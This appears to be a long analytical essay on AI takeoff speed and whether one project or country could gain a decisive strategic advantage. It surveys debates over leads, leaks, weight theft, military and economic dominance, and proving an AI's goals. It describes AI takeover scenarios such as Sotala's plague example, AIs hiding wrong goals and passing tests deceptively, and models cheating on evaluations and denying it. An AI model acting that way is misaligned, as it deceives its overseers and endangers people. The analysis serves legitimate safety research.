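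Hanson views intelligence as a large collection of skills. In his 2014 response to Bostrom's book, he wrote that a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good software modules. To get ahead of the rest of the world, a project would have to improve most of them faster than all other innovators combined. Those innovators can trade improvements with one another and spend the proceeds on further work, while a project that isolates itself gives up that income. Hanson compared the idea of a single winning project to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

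Yudkowsky expected the important gains to come from changes to an AI's basic design, which would make it better at many tasks at once, including further improving its own design. He also doubted that AIs built in different ways could trade much of what they had learned, because a part of one would not simply work in another. Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" that projects that found ways to share would beat those that built everything themselves.

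Hanson and Yudkowsky have each been partly right. The transformer proved useful far beyond translation. Yudkowsky expected such general gains, which are hard to reconcile with Hanson's view that there is no single place where one could improve intelligence. But the gain did not stay in one project, because Google's researchers published the transformer and the whole industry built on it. Distillation also suggests that one AI can pass on more of what it has learned than Yudkowsky thought, even to an AI with a different design. We don't know what would have happened if Google had kept the transformer secret.

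It also matters when the leader reaches the crossover, the point after which its progress comes mostly from its own AI. In the online discussion of Bostrom's book, KatjaGrace pointed out that before the crossover most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Hanson's argument is strongest in that period. After the crossover, the outside world's larger number of innovators matters less.

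In the same discussion, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could give one project an overwhelming lead, especially if they came as a surprise. He could imagine a company suddenly going from 0.01 percent of the world's resources to 90 percent because AI research capacity turned out to be worth far more than anyone had thought. If people saw the change coming, they would bid up the price of that capacity in advance and the company would gain much less. Christiano thought such a surprise was fairly unlikely.

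### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a gradual takeoff could still produce a single winner, though many people had concluded otherwise from arguments like Hanson's and Christiano's. He accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

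The argument claims that a country thirty years ahead of all others during the industrial era could have conquered them. If everything moves 10 to 100 times faster during takeoff, the equivalent lead is 0.3 to 3 years. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology today, so a project would only have to keep one for a few years. Whether such a lead would allow domination is a separate question.

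To show how, Kokotajlo imagined projects that make discoveries and choose whether to publish or hoard them. Every project can use its own hoard plus everything public, so the project with the largest hoard has the most ideas to work with. If having more ideas also speeds up discovery, its hoard grows fastest and the gap widens. The leading project never has to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, which Hanson had thought so implausible.

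The project also has to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo argued that even as research sped up enormously, leaks and spying would become only slightly more common, because leaks and spying depend on people and human institutions. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but secrets are much harder to protect across a whole economy than within a company.

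Christiano replied in the comments that the weak point was money. Inventors let others use their inventions because the payments finance more inventions, he argued, so a project that refuses to sell will fall behind competitors that sell. In a very fast-growing economy, backers who could afford the project one year might be comparatively poor three years later. Kokotajlo replied that investors or a wealthy parent company could keep a project going for years. His post had already given the example of DeepMind, an AI laboratory that was losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year. He also suggested that a government could tax the booming economy to pay for a secret project. Dai proposed a simpler solution, selling the use of an invention while keeping its workings private, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies now do roughly this when they charge for access to their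 models, although others can learn some of the secret through distillation, which involves training another model on the outputs.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has hoarded 300 ideas and its nearest rival discovers 100 a year, so the project is three years ahead. If research everywhere then becomes ten times faster, the rival discovers 1,000 a year and can find the same 300 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need a hoard of 3,000 ideas.

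He compares the projects to identical cars accelerating on a slip road. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car remains three seconds behind. Likewise, in the two-project calculation above, the ratio rises to 31 while the lead stays at three months. This pattern requires each project to make all its own progress and keep all of it.

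Suppose instead that the leader makes only 10 percent of its discoveries itself and takes the other 90 percent from public research. Most of the acceleration then helps its rivals too. The leader's advantage in discoveries grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

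Kokotajlo therefore withdrew the argument, though he didn't entirely give up its conclusion. He thought it would probably be enough for one corporation to do 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. When a reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all, he allowed that it might and called his model "a bit janky". If weapons work better because their makers know more, and not because they knew it sooner, the mistake weakens his argument less than he thought.

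### Do leaks speed up when research does?

Kokotajlo defended his claim that leaks and spying happen at a human pace in a later online exchange with Tom Davidson. He argued that if a country with superintelligent AI is advancing 100 times as fast as normal, foreign engineers will still need the usual months or years to reverse-engineer its products, which will be obsolete by then.

Davidson asked why copying should speed up less than inventing when AI can help with both. Copying ought to be easier, since the copier starts with a working product or at least a public demonstration. He also thought more technology spreads through sales and publications than through spies and hackers, so better security might not slow the spread much.

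Davidson and Kokotajlo were picturing different followers. Davidson had assumed that the copiers would have AI almost as good as the leader's, and Kokotajlo agreed that copying might well then become almost 100 times faster too. Kokotajlo was thinking of followers who had only human engineers, or AI from an earlier stage of the intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, a project six months behind does not yet have AI that matches the best human researchers when the leader's research is running at 100 times normal speed.

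Davidson accepted that six months would be a very large gap in such a scenario. He estimated that it might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. But he expected the software explosion to stall eventually, after which followers would get AI about as good as the leader's. If building robots and factories then took many years, the followers could still catch up. Kokotajlo expected the industrial expansion to overlap with the software explosion and to be too fast for followers to catch up.

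How much leaks help a follower therefore depends on how far behind it already is. A follower a few weeks behind has nearly the same AI as the leader to help it copy. One that is six months behind when takeoff is at its fastest may copy too slowly for it to matter. This makes small leads less stable than large ones, much as in Bostrom's cyclist analogy.

### Theft in the middle of an explosion

Kokotajlo also expected spying to become harder during an intelligence explosion, because AI systems that foreign agents couldn't bribe would replace the people who know the secrets. Hacking would also be harder if the leader's AI were better at defence than the attacker's was at attack. This may be true late in a takeoff, but it doesn't protect a company whose security is weak at the start.

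A follower can also steal a finished model by copying its weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model does. The follower then has the model itself, without having to understand a research paper and build something from it. If the model can do AI research, it could help the follower catch up on everything else.

In his November 2026 interview with Patel, Christiano warned that security at the leading companies was too weak, and that China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. He was speaking as a private citizen, although he had recently joined OpenAI's board. The companies would then be unable to slow down, he said, even if they saw their models behaving dangerously. Holding back a dangerous model wouldn't solve the problem, because there was a good chance that the model, or the techniques for building it, would leak while the company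 waited. He wanted the companies to pause further progress in algorithms until they could protect both the models and the techniques.

*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) takes a similar view and cites a break-in at OpenAI. In July the security startup Hacktron got into the company by taking over two employee accounts. Harjas argues that if a startup could do that, a hostile state could easily steal the company's secrets. The break-in is good evidence of weak security, but it doesn't show that an attacker could copy a frontier model unnoticed.

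A thief would still need computers to continue the research. If research speed were proportional to computing power, a thief with a seventh of the leader's supply, which is roughly China's supply relative to that of the United States, would need seven months to do what the leader could do in one. The leader would keep some of its advantage if it kept working, but if it paused for more than about six months to check whether its AI was safe, the thief would finish that work first. Theft is therefore especially damaging to a cautious project, and the build-first plan requires a cautious project with enough time to finish a proof.

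### Measured leads at the end of 2026

The leads among top AI developers are currently very small. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. About a week after they published that figure, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched it.

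Google is slightly further back. In the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon a score of 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 at the beginning of September, so Google took at most about seven weeks to match its score. This was the closest Google had been to the frontier since February.

Which model leads also depends on the subject. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the general index but three points behind it in software engineering. If takeoff depends on automating AI research, a lead in software engineering may matter more than a lead in mathematics or on the general index.

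The gap is larger between these companies and developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On December 3, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

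These numbers depend on when they are measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle. Raschka lists lags at release for earlier models that range from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1, with no clear trend towards a lasting lead.

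Mozilla also compares the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete. It estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months and that closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. The exponential version of the two-project example gives the same ratio if closed models double their task length every 5.5 months. If that doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 2.8. Mozilla estimates that open models have been improving faster than closed ones, doubling their task length every 3.9 months. If open models kept that pace and closed models kept doubling every 5.5 months, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but estimates like these change considerably with each new model.

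In cybersecurity, the lag is somewhat longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten during most of 2025. Its later tests, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggest that the gap has broadly held. On three simulated networks, Kimi performed about as well as a model that Anthropic had released in June. So followers are reaching the leaders' earlier capabilities after a fairly steady delay, even in a field where the leaders have strong reasons to restrict access.

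Small leads like these could still become large. Under Chan and colleagues' average growth figures, a project three months ahead in software quality would start an intelligence explosion with software about 1.5 times as good as its follower's. After nine doublings, its software would be about 14 times as good, provided that nothing leaked and both projects had the same computers. With a two-week lead, it would be about twice as good at that point. If growth follows that path, the gap between the top companies and the open-weight developers matters far more than the gaps among the top companies, unless a top company lengthens its lead before the explosion begins.

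All these figures compare public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. This distorts the measured lag only if one company waits longer than the other before releasing. For example, if the leader holds a model back for three months and the follower releases immediately, a public lag of three months corresponds to a real lag of six. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available in October, a few weeks before its weights were, so counting from the release of the weights makes Moonshot look slower than it is.

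In September, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI did not think that staff at OpenAI or Anthropic were seeing anything specific that outsiders couldn't. In an interview with Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, he said that internal measures, such as how much computing power a new training method saves, could give an early warning before better models appeared. He saw no sign that those measures were "going crazy", though he said he didn't have full information. Outsiders may not have better information when they most need it. In the scenario Kokotajlo sketched in 2019, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the transition and hoard their discoveries. Public scores would then change little while the real gap was growing fastest.

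## When a lead in capability becomes a decisive advantage

A project can be far ahead of its rivals and still have no power over them. To dominate them, it has to turn its better AI into weapons, wealth or some other power that they can't resist, before they catch up or attack. Most of the literature is about two ways of doing this, one military and one economic.

### The military route

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for a quick military victory in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on superintelligence. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000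 tanks.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to the coalition's 20 to 30 year lead in the Gulf War. He also thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". By the Gulf War standard, a three-month lead would be enough only if military technology advanced 80 to 120 times as fast as normal. But Aschenbrenner also thinks months could matter because the leader might have superhuman AI while its rival's AI was only about as capable as people. The leader might then shut down the rival's forces by hacking, or use small drone swarms to threaten the rival's leaders with death.

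Iraq had no nuclear weapons, whereas a nuclear power can deter even a much stronger enemy if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2025, and Lalwani described three ways to remove the threat of retaliation. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, cut the communications that leaders use to order a launch, or build missile defences that stop whatever survives. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make all this possible, with sensors that find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

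Submarines are the hardest target. Radar doesn't work well through seawater, the oceans are vast and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, but defenders could confuse it by playing recordings of submarines underwater. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker has to destroy every submarine. Suppose ten are at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. Raising it to 99 percent would require a 99.9 percent chance for each submarine.

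AI is probably better suited to finding missile launchers that travel by road, because the United States already collects more satellite and signals data than its analysts can read. But the defender has cheap responses, such as decoys, netting over roads and faster vehicles. An attack on communications may be more promising, because even leaders in bunkers 700 metres underground need networks to reach their forces.

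Nobody can rehearse these attacks against the real target. A president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on an AI system's report that it had located all of the enemy's. The enemy could also prepare to retaliate without orders from its leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Automation could preserve deterrence, but it would also make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

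Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress is faster than other countries' efforts to protect their arsenals. Major changes to those arsenals take a long time. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first of the US Navy's new Columbia-class submarines formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Decoys are much quicker to build, but only a country that knows it is in danger will build them. A rival would notice if the leader filled the ocean with sensors, but it might not notice a sudden improvement in the software that interprets data from existing ones. Aschenbrenner's claim about months is therefore most plausible for hacking and intelligence analysis, which don't require new factories.

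Most other weapons do require factories. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that military strength mainly depends on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Even if AI could design a better drone in an afternoon, producing a million of them could still take years, especially if robotics progresses slowly. Armed forces also have to test new equipment and change their plans and training. Aschenbrenner himself expects the full industrial advantage to take up to a decade.

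### Rivals who see it coming

A country that expects to lose everything in five years has a reason to attack now. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure other countries about its AI, argues that these countries could consider the risk of nuclear war worth taking to avoid a threat to their sovereignty. They would also have less drastic options. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a well-resourced state could currently halt work at a data centre almost immediately through sabotage or a missile strike.

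Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed turning this threat into a system of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states expect rivals to wreck any project aimed at superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it could stop progress permanently, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that are easy targets. But a delay might be enough for followers to catch up.

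*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to compare the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can, with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a first strike becomes worthwhile when the prize for winning exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π,

where π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the cost of nuclear war and I is the cost of making the attempt. If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize has to be worth about 12 when the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, and 910 when it has a 10 percent chance. So the ability to retaliate, which lowers π, makes patience the better choice.

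The paper assumes that the winner of an AGI race dominates completely, that the loser can't retaliate, and that a country that waits doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe, because its rival may go ahead anyway. It follows from these assumptions that waiting doesn't help. But Lalwani and Winter-Levy dispute the assumption of complete dominance. If the loser keeps a working nuclear arsenal, it can still retaliate, and coming second is much less frightening.

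### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader might avoid all this by getting richer. Tom Davidson examines the possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), setting aside whether other countries would use force to prevent it. At present, two economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. Davidson argues this could change once AI and robots do all the work, because a country could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger.

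His simplest model gives output as Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. This is the same runaway curve as in the two-project example, applied to an economy instead of an AI's capability. Suppose one country starts with 60 percent of world output and the rest of the world, trading as a bloc, has 40 percent. By the time the bloc has doubled its output, the leader has quadrupled its own and produces 75 percent of the total. By the time the bloc has nearly tripled its starting output, the leader produces 99 percent.

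The leader has to start with more than half of world output because countries that trade grow as a unit. The United States produces about a quarter, so if everyone got the technology at once, the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow it. But leading in AI might raise the US share first. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. A share of a quarter can't rise eightfold, but if US output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would be 8/11, or 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

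No country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade would be expensive. For example, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip-manufacturing machines. Davidson thinks a leader might still cut off trade, because an economy that was doubling every year, or even every week, would soon recover from a temporary loss of output.

He considers the spread of technology a much more serious obstacle. Followers can copy what the leader has to invent, as Japan and China did during the twentieth century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. An American AI might teach workers in Germany to build advanced robots in existing factories, and those robots would then build the next generation there. The US government could ban such sales,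 but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely take the form of an American-led bloc extending its existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also do it, since it could override companies that wanted to sell abroad. Members of a bloc might hesitate because if 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the other 25.

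A leader that succeeded might lose its advantage once technology reached its limits and everyone else caught up. Davidson suggests it could prevent this by claiming resources in space while still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so nearly all of it is available only in space. A country with 90 percent of world output could make its position permanent by taking 90 percent of the solar system's resources.

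A single company would find all this harder. Davidson imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world in nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month. Davidson had estimated that doubling would take about a year immediately after AGI, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years. He later decided that the AI available after a software explosion might double capital much faster. Governments would probably intervene before the company overtook the rest of the world. Christiano similarly thought, in a comment on KatjaGrace's discussion of Bostrom's book, that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing everyone else's.

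### RAND's model of lasting leads

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models when an early lead lasts and when it fades. The model follows the gaps between two blocs in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in how much hardware they have. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial advantages have worn off, the first two gaps change as follows:

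dx/dt = ax + βz

dz/dt = ρx + bz

Here x is the gap in quality and z is the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale. If a is negative, the follower tends to catch up in quality, for instance by copying. A value of −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years if nothing else affected it. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, as in an intelligence explosion. The corresponding number for the gap in use is b, which Sytsma always makes negative. The parameter β measures how much a bloc's AI improves through use, and ρ measures how strongly improvements in AI lead to wider use.

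A lead can grow even when a and b are both negative, provided that βρ is greater than ab. In one of Sytsma's examples, a and b are −0.2, while β and ρ are 0.9. The follower is catching up quickly in both respects, but the lead still grows because βρ is 0.81 and ab is only 0.04. In another example, AI progress has stalled, and the lead disappears because βρ is 0.005 and ab is 0.0625.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with parameter values drawn at random from wide ranges. About 20 percent moved back towards equality. Between 39 and 62 percent reached a 100-fold gap in income within 20 years, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly investment responded to it. Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 percent included an intelligence explosion. In nearly all of the remaining 4 percent, the leader spent its extra income on hardware, which let it use more AI, improve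 that AI faster and earn still more.

These percentages are weak evidence of how likely each outcome is in reality. Sytsma drew the parameter *a* uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion built in. The model is more informative about how leads grow and how a follower might respond. Even with an intelligence explosion, the gap took about ten years on average to reach 100-fold, so a large economic advantage could arrive long after the AI that made it possible.

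Sytsma also tested a follower that waits until the leader has five times its income and then tries to restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and construction. The strongest restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of those with one. Sytsma's follower therefore has to work hard, and early, to keep the leader from growing, while in Davidson's account it is the leader that has to make the effort, to keep technology from spreading.

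Sytsma stresses that economic dominance doesn't necessarily let a country coerce others. Winter-Levy points out that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but there are limits to what the United States can make Russia do, because Russia can threaten nuclear escalation over anything it cares about enough. Even a country with 99 percent of world output would have to overcome that threat, though it would have far more resources for doing so.

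### How far ahead is far enough?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single advance would be decisive. Each level of AI may give only a modest advantage over the last, whereas people who want their country to race for AGI often seem to imagine a level that beats all lower ones, including the one just before. If the advantages are modest, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a report from the think tank IAPS, likewise argues that China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always stays nearly as good as America's.

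How hard it is to get 15 levels ahead depends on the shape of takeoff. Suppose each level is a doubling in software quality and the leader starts three months ahead. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the leader stays two thirds of a level ahead, and a 15-level gap would require a lead of more than five and a half years. If each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before, as in Chan and colleagues' average estimates, the gap grows to almost four levels after the leader's ninth doubling. It reaches 15 levels after about 22 doublings, when the follower has completed about seven.

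A runaway takeoff can therefore turn a small lead into a large one, but only after many doublings. Twenty-two doublings would make the software about four million times as good, and the estimates behind this calculation may stop holding long before then. If progress stalled after nine doublings, the leader would never get more than about four levels ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue instead that an intelligence explosion would make people more likely to lose control of their AI, in which case no country would hold a decisive advantage. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but a much weaker objection to the build-first plan, which Yudkowsky designed mainly for a world in which the AI itself has the power.

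The necessary lead could also be small. Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that an AI only has to be better at some form of attack than humanity is at defending against it. Defenders have to stop every attack, because one success is enough. In his example, an AI that is very good at biological warfare and moderately good at logistics and production releases several plagues, then uses drone factories it has legally bought to take over what people have left behind.

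But the AI has to survive after it wins. If it needed electricity from power stations that people run, killing those people would destroy it too, unless it could run the stations itself. This dependence will protect people less as companies automate more of the economy. A plague doesn't help a government much, since its own citizens could catch it. Sotala's argument therefore applies better to an AI acting for itself than to a country using AI as a weapon.

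### Would the holder use it?

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't take over the world. Bostrom uses this case to ask whether someone with a decisive advantage would form a singleton. The United States could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy any other country's nuclear programme, or used its monopoly to bargain for a strong world government that controlled all nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts that people seriously discussed these options at the time.

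The American nuclear monopoly may not have been decisive. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's book pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few more cities might not have defeated it, and it might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The United States also had little time to use its advantage. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, puts the Soviet arsenal at 300 to 400 warheads by 1953. Common historical estimates are nearer 120, but even that many would have made a first strike very dangerous.

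Winter-Levy thinks American leaders also held back because they expected the public to reject an unprovoked nuclear attack and didn't want to start another war. He adds that an overwhelming technological lead doesn't always bring political control. The United States lost the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far better weapons than its enemies.

Bostrom argues that an AI might have fewer reasons to hold back than a human government would. People and governments are usually cautious about gambling with what they already have, since losing everything would hurt them more than doubling it would help. An AI might value every additional unit of resources equally. If it controlled 1 percent of the world, it would prefer a gamble with a 10 percent chance of controlling everything and a 90 percent chance of destruction to keeping its share, because the gamble's expected value would be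 ten times as high. A government also has to worry about which of its own factions would benefit from a victory, and about officials who might refuse to carry out the plan. An AI whose copies all shared the same goals wouldn't have these problems.

An AI would not necessarily attack as soon as it could. Sotala points out that an AI's values affect how much capability it needs. An AI that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi might willingly destroy civilisation to remove a possible threat, whereas one that wanted people now alive to be happy would need a much less destructive way of taking over, which might require far more capability. Either AI might attack sooner, before it was sure that it could survive without people, if it feared that they would shut it down.

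### Speed and the number of winners

A fast takeoff and a single winner can each occur without the other, although the argument behind the build-first plan assumes they occur together. The table gives an example of each combination, counting a takeoff as slow if it lasts years or decades.

| | One winner | Several winners |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | The leader gains overwhelming power before anyone else's takeoff begins | A close rival, or one that steals the leader's AI, goes through takeoff at nearly the same time |
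| Slow takeoff | A bloc keeps its technology to itself for years, or one AI becomes unstoppable in a single kind of attack | Technology spreads through trade and copying, and rivals stay close |

A fast takeoff could have several winners if a rival stole the leader's AI and used it to start an intelligence explosion of its own. Aschenbrenner warns that China might even finish first if it took fewer precautions than the United States. Two companies could also both win without theft if they started almost level and progress slowed before the gap between them grew large. Their AIs might then both be far beyond human ability, with neither company able to dominate the other.

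A slow takeoff could have one winner if a lead lasted long enough. Davidson's American-led bloc could outgrow everyone else over many years, and of Sytsma's 2,024 runs with a 100-fold gap, 82 reached that gap without an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo also tried to describe this outcome in his argument about hoarded ideas, though he withdrew much of it. Sotala's AI could also win gradually, by improving at biological warfare until nobody could stop it. In a slow takeoff, however, several AIs might reach that level within months of one another, and any of them could do enormous damage without being able to control the rest.

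Takeoff speed still affects how likely each outcome is, since a slow takeoff gives followers more time to copy the leader, restrict its supplies or attack its data centres. But the extra time helps only if they use it. If a bloc kept its export controls in place for 20 years and its rivals never agreed on a response, it could become as dominant as a project that took off in a week.

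## Whether the first system's goals must be guaranteed correct

If a single AI gained a decisive advantage with the wrong goals, nobody could switch it off, and it would refuse new goals just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. It could do terrible harm without hating anyone. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine an AI that takes all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for its own projects, leaving none of the energy people need to live.

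Merely outdated goals would also be a loss. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that an AI with the moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to restore slavery. They also think most random changes to an AI's values would make those values worse. The goals therefore need a reliable way to improve, and proving that they never change would not be enough.

The last chance to correct an AI comes just before it gains a decisive strategic advantage, which may be long after its launch. If it needed years to build factories and outgrow everyone else, people would have years to notice that something was wrong. In a fast takeoff they might have days, so Sotala thinks a hard takeoff makes it much more important to get the AI's values right on the first try. But extra time helps less if the AI hides its goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected that an unsafe AI might act benevolently until it was powerful,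 because people would destroy it if they knew what it wanted.

### Why Yudkowsky wanted proof

Small risks add up when an AI keeps rewriting itself, as in the earlier example of a million code changes. If each of 10,000 rewrites were 99.99 percent likely to preserve the AI's goals, the goals would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving them all. Raising that chance to 99 percent would require a failure rate of about one in a million per rewrite. Even with tests that caught every failure, someone would have to observe about three million rewrites without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was that low.

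A proof that every rewrite the AI can make preserves its goals could stop the risk from accumulating. The proof might still rely on a false assumption, for instance about the hardware. If the chance of that were 5 percent, the goals would have at least a 95 percent chance of surviving any number of rewrites.

The 37 percent figure assumes that each rewrite is equally likely to fail and that failures are independent. At the other extreme, all the rewrites might share one possible flaw, so that either all of them preserve the goals or none do, and the goals would then have a 99.99 percent chance of surviving. An AI might also get better at checking its rewrites. If the first rewrite had a 0.5 percent chance of failing and each later one had half the risk of the one before, the goals would have about a 99 percent chance of surviving any number of rewrites. This is plausible because an AI whose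 goals are intact has a reason to protect them. But its code might also become harder to check as it grew more complex, and we don't know which effect would be stronger.

Deception is a more serious problem for testing than having too few tests. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an AI has the wrong goals. Suppose also that an AI with the wrong goals would pass any given test 90 percent of the time, while one with the right goals would always pass. If the AI passes 50 independent tests, the chance that its goals are wrong falls to about 0.1 percent. But if an AI with the wrong goals can recognise tests and always passes them, the chance stays at 20 percent however many tests the AI passes.

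Current models give some grounds for this worry. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Denying a shortcut is far less serious than hiding a plan to take over the world, but it means developers can't rely on a model's own account of what it did.

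### From "no second chance" to proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy accepts that a mistake would be irreversible but draws the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky's, because he doubts that proof can rule one out. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his argument from a podcast interview. Yampolskiy thinks that proofs about software can approach certainty but never reach it, especially when the software modifies itself. A self-modifying AI could also store part of its code somewhere the proof doesn't cover. He compares permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. If he is right, the lack of a second chance is a reason not to build superintelligence at all.

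Koçak and colleagues contrast him with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks developers can manage the risks by improving AI gradually and creating countermeasures as they go. LeCun also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage. The two men agree about what AI can do now, and both regard human extinction as unacceptable. Their dispute about safety is largely about takeoff, because they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

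Someone who accepts that failure would be permanent might still settle for high reliability, because waiting for certainty is also risky. If humanity faced a 0.1 percent chance each year of some other permanent catastrophe that a good superintelligence would prevent, cutting the AI's risk of failure from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would justify a delay of up to about nine years. If proving the AI's goals correct took thirty years, waiting for the proof would add more risk than it removed.

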